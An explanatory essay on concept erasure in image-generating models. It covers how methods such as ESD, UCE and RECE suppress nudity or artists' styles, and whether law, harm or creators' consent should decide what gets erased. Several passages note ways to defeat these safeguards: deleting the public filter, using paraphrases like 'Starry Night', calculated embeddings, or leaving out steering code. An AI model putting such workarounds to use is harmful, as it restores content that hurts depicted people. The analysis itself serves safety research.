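# Choosing what to erase from image-generating AI: law, harm and creators' consent

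## How concepts are erased from image models, and which ones researchers choose

Concept erasure means editing a trained image-generating model so that it stops producing a chosen subject, style or kind of content. This erasure target may be nudity, a cartoon character, a celebrity's face or a particular painter's style. Research grew rapidly in 2023, some months after the public release of Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download and run to make pictures from written descriptions.

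Older safeguards looked weak once people could download the models. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked explicit pictures, but the code was public, so users could switch the filter off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit pictures from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and that the new model still produced some nudity. With concept erasure, developers could instead change an existing model's weights, the numbers inside it, in about an hour and then distribute the changed model.

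Researchers give three rationales for choosing what to erase. The legal rationale is that developers should erase whatever would infringe someone's rights, above all copyright. The harm rationale is that they should erase what injures people, whether or not a law forbids it. The consent rationale is that they should respect creators' wishes, so a model should not imitate a painter who has not agreed to it, even if the imitation is lawful and does the painter no harm. These rationales often support erasing different things. For example, most nudity is lawful, and an illustrator may object to pictures that no court would stop.

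### From noise to picture

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. Engineers add random noise to a captioned picture and train a neural network to predict that noise. They repeat this with an enormous number of pictures and every amount of noise, from faint grain to pure static. Given any partly noisy picture and any caption, the trained network can then estimate which part of the picture is noise.

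To generate a picture, the program runs this process backwards, starting from pure noise. In each round, the network predicts the noise in the picture, and the program subtracts some of it and feeds the slightly cleaner picture back in. After perhaps fifty rounds, the picture is finished. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

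A text encoder turns the words of the user's prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. Inside the denoising network, cross-attention layers compare each region of the emerging picture with each word and pass information from the matching words to that region. The network's other layers do not take the prompt as input, and many of them relate parts of the picture to one another.

Left at that, the prompt has a fairly weak pull, so the program exaggerates it. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program combines the two:

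$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the half-finished picture at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, and $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to that prediction. The guidance scale $\alpha$, commonly set to 7.5, multiplies this difference. Engineers call this classifier-free guidance. The first well-known erasure method uses the same bracketed term with its sign reversed.

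### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues called their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. Its aim is to make a picture less probable the better it fits the unwanted concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

$\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones. $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model produces picture $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to concept $c$ describing that picture. The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the original model would produce two pictures equally often, and the probability it assigns to "Van Gogh" is 0.9 for the first and 0.01 for the second. With $\eta = 1$, the edited model should produce the second picture ninety times as often as the first.

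Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a model of this size. Fortunately nobody has to, because a diffusion model's noise prediction already corresponds to a slope: it gives the direction in which a small change would make the picture more probable. Taking logarithms turns the division above into a subtraction, and Bayes' rule rewrites $P(c \mid x)$ in terms of two slopes that the model can supply, one with the prompt and one without. Out of this comes the training rule:

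$$\epsilon_{\text{edited}}(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t, t)]$$

The left side is the noise that the edited model predicts when the prompt names the concept. The right side comes from a frozen copy of the original model, which serves as the teacher. The bracketed term is the same as in classifier-free guidance, but it is subtracted instead of added.

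In training, the model being edited starts a picture from the prompt "Van Gogh" and stops partway. The frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that half-finished picture twice, with the words "Van Gogh" and without them. The program subtracts the change the words made, scaled by $\eta$, from the prediction without them, and adjusts the edited model so that its prediction for "Van Gogh" moves towards the result. After 1,000 adjustments, the words "Van Gogh" push pictures away from whatever the original model had associated with them. The developer supplies only the name, and no paintings, because the frozen copy already contains what the original model learned about the painter.

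In tests on nudity, an edit with a strength of $\eta = 1$ eliminated 83% of nude pictures, with a 7% loss of accuracy on ordinary objects. Raising $\eta$ to 10 eliminated 92% of nude pictures, but the loss of accuracy rose to 34%.

### The choice of layers is a choice of values

The developer also has to choose which weights the training may change. For erasing named artistic styles, Gandikota and colleagues recommended ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. They recommended ESD-u, which changes the other layers, for erasing nudity.

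When the researchers examined the model as it generated images of cars, they found that the cross-attention layers contributed to the car only if the word "car" was in the prompt, while self-attention layers contributed regardless. Editing the cross-attention layers therefore gives prompt-specific erasure, which works mainly when the user names the target. Editing the other layers gives something closer to global erasure, which should work whatever the user types. Many prompts that lead to nude images never mention nudity, so a prompt-specific edit would fail to prevent many of the images it was meant to stop.

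When used to erase Van Gogh's style, the global edit, ESD-u, also removed features of that style from pictures in other artists' styles. Those styles are neighbouring concepts, meaning concepts close to the target that the model should still be able to produce. ESD-x mostly left them unchanged.

This recommendation is partly technical, but it is also a judgment about whose loss counts. For nudity, the researchers accepted damage to unrelated requests in return for wide coverage. For styles, they prioritised preserving neighbouring styles and accepted that a user might still get an artist's look by describing it without the name. ESD-x could satisfy an illustrator who objects to their name being used as a command for making pictures, but it leaves much of the complaint unanswered if they object to the pictures themselves.

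The two kinds of erasure are not sharply distinct. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then requested the tower by its usual name. The original model had shown the tower in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models showed it in 38 on average. The edit therefore affected more than the exact words erased, but the tower still appeared about half as often as before. Users can find such gaps without much ingenuity. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Growth Inhibitors for Suppressing Inappropriate Image Concepts in Diffusion Models* that the title "Starry Night" is enough to bring up Van Gogh's style without his name in the prompt.

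### What later methods changed

Later work made erasure much faster. ESD took 3,720 seconds on one graphics card when Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, timed it. Their own method, RECE, took 3.4 seconds, and an earlier one on which they built, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), took 1.2. Both replace gradual training with a closed-form edit, meaning that a formula gives the new weights directly. The weights in question are the matrices $W$ through which cross-attention reads the prompt, about 2% of the denoising network. The formula finds the $W$ that minimises

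$$\sum_i \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert W - W^{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

In the first term, $c_i$ is the embedding of a target, such as "nudity", and $c_i^{*}$ is the embedding of a replacement, such as an empty text. The term is small when the edited model treats the target as the old model treated the replacement. The second term limits changes to how the model treats a list of other concepts $c_j$, and the third keeps the whole edit small. RECE adds further rounds, in each of which it calculates an input that would still bring back the erased concept and erases that too.

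The formula also requires the developer to choose what should appear instead of the target. In *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) map "Van Gogh" to "artist" and "naked" to "clothed". Their method, ErasePro, requires an exact match between target and replacement, whereas UCE accepts an approximate one. It also spreads the change over many layers, beginning in the text encoder. To protect other concepts, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, confine the edit to mathematical directions that a set of ordinary concepts hardly uses.

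Other researchers leave the image model's weights unchanged and steer each picture as the model generates it. GIE, a method by Chen, Li and colleagues, finds the features of the developing picture that respond to the target word and weakens them. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records the network's internal signals for prompts with and without the target, then uses the signals from the prompts without it wherever the two differ. Steering works immediately and doesn't require retraining the model, but anyone who has the code can leave it out.

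Some recent methods still use training. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for images that pass a nudity detector and still match a cleaned-up caption. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the text encoder, which takes about five seconds. Training continues until a second network can no longer distinguish the encoder's output for a prompt containing the target concept from its output for a similar prompt without it.

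Most of the early work used Stable Diffusion 1.4, but later papers include other models. Farashah and colleagues also test version 3.5, which has a different architecture. *HyperErase* (2026) and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) cover members of the newer FLUX family, and *Obliviate* (2026) deals with autoregressive generators, which build a picture one piece at a time.

Researchers often describe all of this as removing a concept, but this section distinguishes removal from suppression. Removal means taking particular items out of the training data and retraining, so that those items cannot have influenced the model. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely, or blocking them, whether or not the model still holds the information. By these definitions, ESD and every later method above are forms of suppression, even though Gandikota and colleagues describe ESD as removing concepts permanently.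 They distinguish their problem from unlearning known training items because a style may come from a large and unknown part of the data. TEA is the clearest example of suppression because it leaves the part of the model that makes the images unchanged. Gong and colleagues found that a UCE-edited model returned landscapes for the word "nudity" but produced nudes again when given a suitably calculated embedding. Removal also has limits, as the nudity in Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests.

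### Which styles, and for what reason

In the founding paper, Gandikota and colleagues give a mix of reasons for erasure from the start. In the abstract they name "sexually explicit content or copyrighted artistic styles" as the outputs that worry people. The first is mainly a concern about harm and the second a legal one. In the introduction they add that imitation may devalue original work, which is a claim about economic injury, and a few lines later they cite the lawsuit that several artists had brought against the makers of Stable Diffusion. They say little about what artists want. They mention tools that artists can use to disguise their pictures before posting them, but their own method is for the model's maker, who types in the name of the concept to erase.

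*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), by Nupur Kumari and colleagues, appeared in the same month and addresses consent more explicitly. It refers to styles the model learned "without the artist's approval", though the same sentence also mentions personal and copyrighted images.

The phrase "copyrighted artistic styles" fits poorly with what Gandikota and colleagues found. Copyright covers works, and whether it ever protects a style is contested. For their main experiment, they chose four artists and a manga series that users had reported Stable Diffusion could imitate, namely Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and *Ajin: Demi-Human*. They saw no direct copies of specific artworks, but they found that the model had captured the styles, and raters in their user study confirmed this. In an appendix, they also erased the styles of five famous artists,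 from Caravaggio to Andy Warhol.

The table sorts the style targets of six papers by the copyright status of the artists' works in late 2026. In the European Union and Britain, copyright lasts for the artist's life plus seventy years, after which the works enter the public domain and anyone may copy them. The United States applies the same term to most works made since 1978, but older published works generally get ninety-five years from publication, so a Picasso published before 1931 is free to copy there.

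| Paper | Reason given | Works in the public domain | In copyright, artist dead | In copyright, artist living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues, 2023 (ESD) | Explicit content, copyright, devalued work | Caravaggio (1571–1610), Rembrandt (1606–1669), Van Gogh (1853–1890) | Picasso (1881–1973), Warhol (1928–1987), Kinkade (1958–2012) | McKernan, Edlin, Eng, *Ajin* (series begun in 2012) |
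| Gong and colleagues, 2024 (RECE) | "Copyright concerns" | Van Gogh | None | McKernan |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 (GIE) | Explicit content, "style copyright infringements" | Hokusai (1760–1849), Van Gogh, Monet (1840–1926) | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 (ErasePro) | Ethical and legal concerns, copyrighted artwork | Van Gogh, Monet | Dalí (1904–1989) | Greg Rutkowski |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 (ActErase) | Safety, copyright, ethics | Leonardo da Vinci (1452–1519), Van Gogh | Picasso | None |
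| Farashah and colleagues, 2026 (TEA) | Harm reduction | Van Gogh | None | McKernan |

Van Gogh is the only artist in every row. The GIE paper's abstract warns of style copyright infringements, but the works of all three painters in the paper are out of copyright. The ErasePro paper illustrates the danger of "copyrighted artwork or nudity" with the prompt "Sunflowers by Van Gogh", a painting that is also out of copyright. The other rationales give little reason to target Van Gogh either, since he can no longer lose commissions to imitators, and nobody can ask for his consent.

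Researchers have kept this habit through several generations of models. *FlowErase-OPD* and *Obliviate* both use Van Gogh as their style target, *HyperErase* uses the same three painters as ActErase, and *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) uses Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet.

Convenience probably explains most of this. Researchers reuse earlier prompts and names so that they can compare their scores with earlier ones. Gong and colleagues used the ESD prompts for ten artists and picked two of them for erasure, Van Gogh and McKernan, and Farashah and colleagues reused that pair. Van Gogh is also easy to score. Sun and colleagues ran an automatic style classifier on pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its top prediction was right for 80% of the Van Gogh pictures, 20% of the Picassos and none of the Leonardos. Leonardo was among its top five predictions for only 26% of the Leonardo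 pictures. If the classifier barely detects a style before erasure, a low score afterwards is little evidence that the method worked.

Van Gogh is a fair stand-in for a living artist as far as the mechanism goes, because the methods need only a name, or a few prompts containing it, and a developer could use a living artist's name instead. But a method's results can differ between artists. Gong and colleagues measured how much an edit changed pictures in the target's style and subtracted how much it changed pictures in other styles, so a higher score means a cleaner edit. Their own method scored 0.23 on Van Gogh and 0.25 on McKernan, and ESD-x scored 0.14 and 0.16. The method from *Ablating Concepts*, however, scored 0.17 on Van Gogh and 0.05 on McKernan. On the same measure, Farashah and colleagues found a gap in the other direction for GLoCE, which scored 0.17 on Van Gogh and 0.34 on McKernan.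 Although two artists are a small sample, a good result on Van Gogh seems a poor guide to how a method will treat working illustrators, whom most of the stated reasons concern.

Some targets fit the legal rationale better than a painter's style does. *Erase but Preserve* (2026) targets copyrighted animation characters, which usually have an identifiable owner with a claim to enforce, and its authors hope to help regulators prevent infringement. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) includes copyrighted characters and celebrities among its examples, but its main comparison again uses Van Gogh for style.

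Erasing a single artwork would fit copyright law more closely still, and ESD could already do this in 2023. That variant adds noise to the actual artwork and trains on the result, instead of on pictures the model generates from a name. Gandikota and colleagues demonstrated it on *The Starry Night*, which the model had memorised. The edit erased the painting but left Van Gogh's general style almost intact, which roughly matches copyright's distinction between a work and a style. However, *The Starry Night* dates from 1889 and is out of copyright. When the researchers erased several artworks at once, the model's versions of other memorised artworks also began to change, but its pictures of other subjects hardly did.

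## The view that the law should set the list

On the legal view, a developer should erase what the law forbids people to make with a model and leave everything else alone, including lawful pictures that offend people and imitations that living artists resent.

Hardly anyone has defended the view as a rule for editing models. Its best arguments come from lawyers and campaigners debating how far the law itself should reach. Put together, they rest on three premises:

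1. The law is public, people can contest it, and those who make it are accountable.
2. AI companies have no comparable mandate to narrow what people may depict.
3. What the law leaves free, legislators and judges have often left free on purpose.

If all of this is right, a company that erases more than the law forbids is overriding a decision that belongs to lawmakers.

### Who gets to decide

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" is a good example of open lawmaking. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Elected members approved it in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the ban, explains why its drafters thought the limits on free expression were justified. The European Commission has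 drafted guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Companies can also make such rules themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office notes in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) that OpenAI designed its image generator DALL·E 3 to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. No legislature voted for that rule, and a user who thinks it too broad can only complain to OpenAI or use another product. An edit to the weights is even harder to contest, because the user may never learn that there was a rule. A model edited so that "Van Gogh" means "artist" still returns a picture, whereas DALL·E 3 declines the request.

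Private rules also tend to block lawful material. In *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2023), a submission to the Copyright Office, the American civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) cites Content ID, YouTube's automatic system for spotting copyrighted material. EFF complains that the system regularly flags lawful videos. Some new creators avoid music altogether so they don't trigger it, and EFF considers music criticism effectively impossible on platforms with such tools.

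The weak point of this view is its comparison between a company and a legislature. Galleries routinely turn away lawful paintings and need no mandate to do so. The First Amendment, the US constitution's protection of speech, restrains the government, not galleries. Defenders of the legal view have to argue that an image model is less like a gallery than like paint, whose maker has no say in what other people express with it. That argument is fairly persuasive for a model on which thousands of other products depend, but much less so for a small studio with many competitors, because users who dislike its list can switch.

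### Why style should stay free

In August 2023 the Copyright Office asked the public whether the law should protect artists against AI outputs that imitate their style. It received more than 10,000 comments on this and its other questions about AI.

EFF bases its answer on substantial similarity, the test US courts use to decide whether a work copies too much protected expression from another. Under this test, copyright owners can already stop a sequel, or a story that borrows a single character, even if most of the new work is original. EFF regards this as the right balance between rewarding creators and letting others build on their work. A ban on imitating style would also prohibit works that are not substantially similar to any other, and "style" is so hard to define that nobody could be sure what the ban covered.

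Pamela Samuelson, an American copyright scholar, made a more technical argument, which the U.S. Copyright Office quotes. Copyright protects particular expression, not ideas. She argued that a style people can recognise only by looking at several works together is far too abstract to protect, and she found it difficult to see how even the stylistic features of a single work could qualify. Google objected on policy grounds, saying that protecting style would "inevitably inhibit creativity and impoverish the public domain". Google makes image generators and stands to gain from a permissive rule, but EFF, which doesn't sell them, came to the same conclusion.

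The Office largely agreed and recommended against including style in a new federal law on digital replicas, which are realistic but false depictions of real people.

These arguments were all about what the state should forbid, so they count against a company's own decision to erase a living painter's style only if the company should not be stricter than the state. When the Office asked whether copyright owners should have to opt in to AI training or be able to opt out, EFF rejected both, arguing that fair use, the US defence that permits some copying, does not depend on permission.

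Samuelson did think artists had a legitimate complaint about the use of their names. When enough people type a living painter's name into a generator, the pictures publicly linked to that painter can far outnumber the painter's own. She thought trade mark law and the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity, could address this more easily than copyright. If courts agreed, it would make sense to erase the name, and a prompt-specific edit such as ESD-x suits that task.

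### When the law is merely late

Sometimes the law doesn't cover a harm because legislators have not yet dealt with it. Stable Diffusion came out in 2022. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the US federal law on publishing intimate images without consent, dates from May 2025. The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply only on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Developers who waited for these two laws would have left their models unchanged for years while people used them to humiliate others.

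The American law also left gaps. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, notes that the Act gives victims no express right to sue. An earlier federal law, from 2022, lets people sue over authentic intimate images, but it is unsettled whether that law covers AI forgeries.

A defender of the legal view can reply that a delay in the law is different from considered permission. On style, the Copyright Office asked the question, read the answers and declined to recommend a new right. It is hard to find a comparable decision to allow the sale of nudification apps in the period when it was legal. This reply seems right, but it means that the law no longer sets the whole list, because where the law is merely late, developers have to choose targets for some other reason, most likely harm. Even on style, the Office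 was tentative. It suggested that the law on imitating a person's style may be undeveloped because near-perfect imitation was difficult until recently, and said it might revisit its conclusion.

### What each law would put on the list

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest entry on the list. The EU ban covers systems that generate it, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations and compliance testing. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 also targets the tool, in a section on *Child sexual abuse image-generators* that makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply something made for creating these images. The maximum sentence is five years, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *Online Safety* that one aim is to cover AI models optimised for this purpose.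 The offence was not yet in force as of July 2026. In the United States, older criminal statutes on child pornography and obscenity cover the images themselves. Because the law prohibits this material in almost any setting, the legal category is nearly the same as the erasure target.

The EU text on intimate images of adults is unusually exact. Jarovsky (2026) quotes the provisions in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The ban also applies if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

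The European Union regulation also specifies what stays lawful: nudes that show no identifiable person, cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, and anything the person has explicitly agreed to. This list is the best evidence for the premise that lawmakers leave some things lawful on purpose. It also shows that the usual research target is much broader than the ban, since an edit that erases "nudity" removes life drawing and invented figures along with the forgeries.

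The regulation does not require anyone to edit weights. Its examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Providers must account for foreseeable attempts to get around their measures, at least those that need no significant technical modification. A filter that users can delete looks weak by that standard, so for downloadable models, concept erasure may be one of the few safeguards that remain in the model file.

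American federal law is about something else: publication. Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a person commits a crime by knowingly publishing a "digital forgery", an intimate image that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. For an adult victim, several further conditions apply:

- The person did not consent to publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
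- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

The public-concern condition is also deliberate, because speech on matters of public concern generally gets stronger constitutional protection, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains. Platforms must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty enforced by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. None of this specifies what a model may generate. The Act treats consent to making an image separately from consent to publishing it, so two identical files can differ in legality because of what somebody did with them afterwards.

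The most serious difficulty for the legal view is that most law judges acts and uses, while erasure removes concepts. The remaining legal regimes also judge acts and uses.

*Digital replicas.* The U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal right covering every individual, famous or not. People would be liable for knowingly distributing an unauthorised replica, "but not the act of creation alone". Existing state rights of publicity vary, and EFF thinks many go too far. Its examples include a ruling against a company that sold portable toilets under the name "Here's Johnny", television host Johnny Carson's catchphrase. If a developer had to choose what to erase based on this area of law, the target would be a named person's face.

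The main US trade mark statute, the Lanham Act, prohibits passing off one's goods as someone else's and other uses of a name or mark that are likely to confuse buyers. The closest thing a developer could erase from a model is a logo or brand name, but a logo in a satirical picture may not confuse anyone.

*Personal data.* Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have an organisation erase data about them. The right depends on specific grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and does not apply where the organisation needs the data for freedom of expression. Each successful request would add a name to the list. The right covers the data itself as well as the pictures a model generates, so if a model's weights contain someone's personal data, suppression may not be enough and the person could have a claim to removal.

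Under copyright law, the natural targets for erasure are particular works that a model has memorised and characters distinctive enough to be protected. People who think the law should set the list disagree about how much of this is the developer's responsibility. EFF argues that a user who deliberately prompts a model into copying a work should bear any liability, and that developers should rarely be liable for what users do, because their tools have substantial lawful uses. On this view, developers have little to erase, except perhaps memorised works. EFF describes memorisation as a rare fault that model makers already try to avoid.

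European policy gives developers more to do. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show how they meet certain duties under the AI Act. Under its copyright chapter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes in full, signatories agree to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users in the documentation. They must give copyright owners a way to complain electronically. The EU's AI Office can enforce the underlying duties from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones, according to the IPWatchdog article *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025).

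The code does not explicitly require erasure. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, noted that the final version dropped a measure aimed at memorisation inside the model and relied instead on safeguards against infringing outputs. A company could meet the commitment with an output filter. The commitment covers the reproduction of training content, so a new picture in a painter's general style would normally fall outside it. The code also states that adhering to it does not constitute compliance with copyright law.

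| Area of law | What a court or regulator has to ask | Nearest erasure target | Lawful pictures the edit would also block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Is this such material, or a system for making it? | Sexual images of children | Very few |
| Intimate images | Is the person identifiable, and did they consent? | Realistic nudity combined with a real person's likeness | Pictures the person agreed to |
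| Digital replicas | Did someone knowingly distribute a false likeness without permission? | A named person's face | Satire, authorised portraits |
| Trade marks | Is this use likely to confuse buyers? | A logo or brand name | Criticism, background detail in a street scene |
| Personal data | Does the person have a ground for erasure, and does an exception apply? | A person's name and face | Pictures protected as free expression |
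| Copyright | Does this output copy too much, and does a defence apply? | A memorised work or a character | Parody and other permitted uses |

A defender of this view can accept the mismatch and shorten the list. Developers would erase only images that are illegal in themselves and capabilities that the law prohibits in a tool, leaving other offences to courts that can look at what a particular user did. This position is consistent and avoids turning a law about conduct into a ban on a subject. But the list would then contain only child sexual abuse material, realistic sexual images of identifiable people where the law covers the generator, and perhaps some memorised works, and it would leave out most of what concept-erasure researchers have erased.

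### One model, many countries

The shorter list also has to work across borders. A British provision on *Purported intimate image generators* makes it an offence to make or supply tools for faking intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance for police on the new offences. The TAKE IT DOWN Act contains no such offence. INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse images, explains in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that the AI Act can apply to providers outside the EU when they place their systems on the EU market.

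A company that runs its own service can apply different rules in different countries, but one that releases weights for download gives everyone the same file. If it erases whatever any country forbids, a government that outlaws mockery of its ruler decides what people everywhere else can draw with the model, even though they have no vote in that country. This would defeat the accountability argument on which the legal view depends. EFF made a related point when it warned the Copyright Office against copying other countries' rules without allowing for differences in how those countries protect speech.

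Copyright raises the same problem. Some early Picassos are free to copy in the United States but stay in copyright in the EU until the end of 2043, so an edit that follows European law would deny American users pictures they are entitled to reproduce. Even within the EU, the Future of Life Institute's text of the code makes signatories responsible for checking how each member state has implemented copyright law. The most workable version of the legal view erases from downloadable weights only what nearly every country forbids, which certainly includes child sexual abuse material, and leaves national rules to whoever runs the model in each country. It offers little protection in countries where nobody enforces those rules, or against a user who runs the model at home.

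## The view that harm should set the list

On the harm view, a developer should choose what to erase based on the harm a model's pictures do to people, whether or not a law covers it. An erasure list that covers only what nearly every country forbids leaves out many people whom AI pictures hurt. Some researchers take the harm view without arguing for it. Farashah and colleagues, for instance, describe their work on explicit content as "motivated by harm reduction".

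The argument is that a fake nude humiliates its subject just as much the day before a ban takes effect as the day after. Developers can find out what a model is capable of, and change it, before the public uses it. Victims can do much less, because pictures spread faster than anyone can take them down, and winning damages years later doesn't undo that. On this view, if an edit that takes an hour or less would prevent a serious injury, the developer should make it.

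Such an edit has to let people go on making harmless pictures, just as the guard on a circular saw has to let them go on cutting wood. The harm view therefore depends heavily on how an edit affects those pictures.

The view also helps developers decide how strong an edit should be, which a list of illegal pictures does not. A stronger setting of ESD removes more nude pictures, but Gandikota and colleagues found that it also does much more damage to pictures of ordinary objects. Whether the stronger setting is worth that damage depends on whom the extra nude pictures would have hurt. If they show invented people, it seems not to be worth it.

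### Who gets hurt

Harm here means a setback to someone's interests, such as their safety, health, privacy, reputation or income. Merely disapproving of something, such as other people looking at nudes, doesn't count as being harmed. A picture can harm the person it depicts, the person who looks at it, or a third party.

The person depicted has the clearest claim. A woman suing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleges that she posted a fully clothed photo of herself and woke the next day to find that the company's chatbot, Grok, had turned it into a revealing bikini picture and posted it on the social network X. She was severely distressed and feared that her employer or colleagues would see it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. The EU's ban on nudification doesn't cover partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, so it might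 not cover a picture like this. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge has refused to pause a suit by women over Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas. That ruling is procedural and does not decide whether the women's allegations are true.

Viewers suffer when a picture shocks or frightens them, especially if they didn't ask for it. A picture can also harm third parties who never see it. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes testing whether the system's infographics could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins. A bioweapons expert judged that a few were accurate enough that they might help. Such an infographic depicts nobody and need not upset the person who requested it. An artist who loses commissions to imitations would also be an injured third party.

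### What the I2P benchmark measures

The Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark, or I2P, is a common test of whether a method reduces harmful pictures. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They chose seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They described these with 26 keywords and phrases, and for each keyword or phrase they collected up to 250 prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained.

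An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but two image classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the full set. The true share is probably lower, because one classifier also tends to flag harmless pictures. But the gap is large enough to show that a list of forbidden words would miss most of the harmful pictures.

Schramowski and colleagues count a picture as inappropriate if it "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety" when someone views it. This definition covers harm to viewers, so a fake nude of a real woman can be rated the same as a nude of an invented one, although only the first harms the woman it shows.

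The same paper unintentionally shows how much this matters. Its method, also called Safe Latent Diffusion, steers each picture away from a list of unwanted terms during generation. The researchers noticed that at medium strength it tended to replace nudity with something like a bikini. The benchmark counts this as a success, although for the woman suing xAI, a bikini picture was the injury.

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues used the I2P prompts to compare two versions of Stable Diffusion. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, which was retrained on filtered data. The retraining was very expensive but cut the number by only about half. One possible reason is that version 2.0 relied on a text encoder whose own training data had not gone through the filter, as Schramowski and colleagues point out. These figures are for models from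 2022 and don't indicate how current generators behave.

Schramowski and colleagues also prompted the model with the name of a country followed by "body", making 100 pictures for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. A widely used model that so often associates Japan with nudity may reinforce a stereotype that affects how others treat Japanese women, most of whom will never see the pictures. With the steering switched on, the average fell to about 9% and Japan's figure to 12%.

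### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI says it has moved away from matching pictures to a list of categories and towards judging "real harmful-output risk", but it still publishes its results by category. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports results for nine categories, and the table pairs each with the people such pictures seem most likely to hurt. That pairing is an interpretation, since OpenAI does not sort its categories by victim. The percentages are the share of test prompts that led to an unsafe picture which the safety system would have let through to the user. They cover Sunburst, one of the two models in the Images 2.5 series, and the older Images 2.0.

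| Category | Who is most likely to be hurt | Images 2.5 (Sunburst) | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Person depicted, viewer | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | The group attacked | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | Viewer | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | Third parties | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | Viewer | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | Voters, person depicted | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | Person depicted | 1.69% | 2.54% |
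| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | Third parties | 2.86% | 2.45% |
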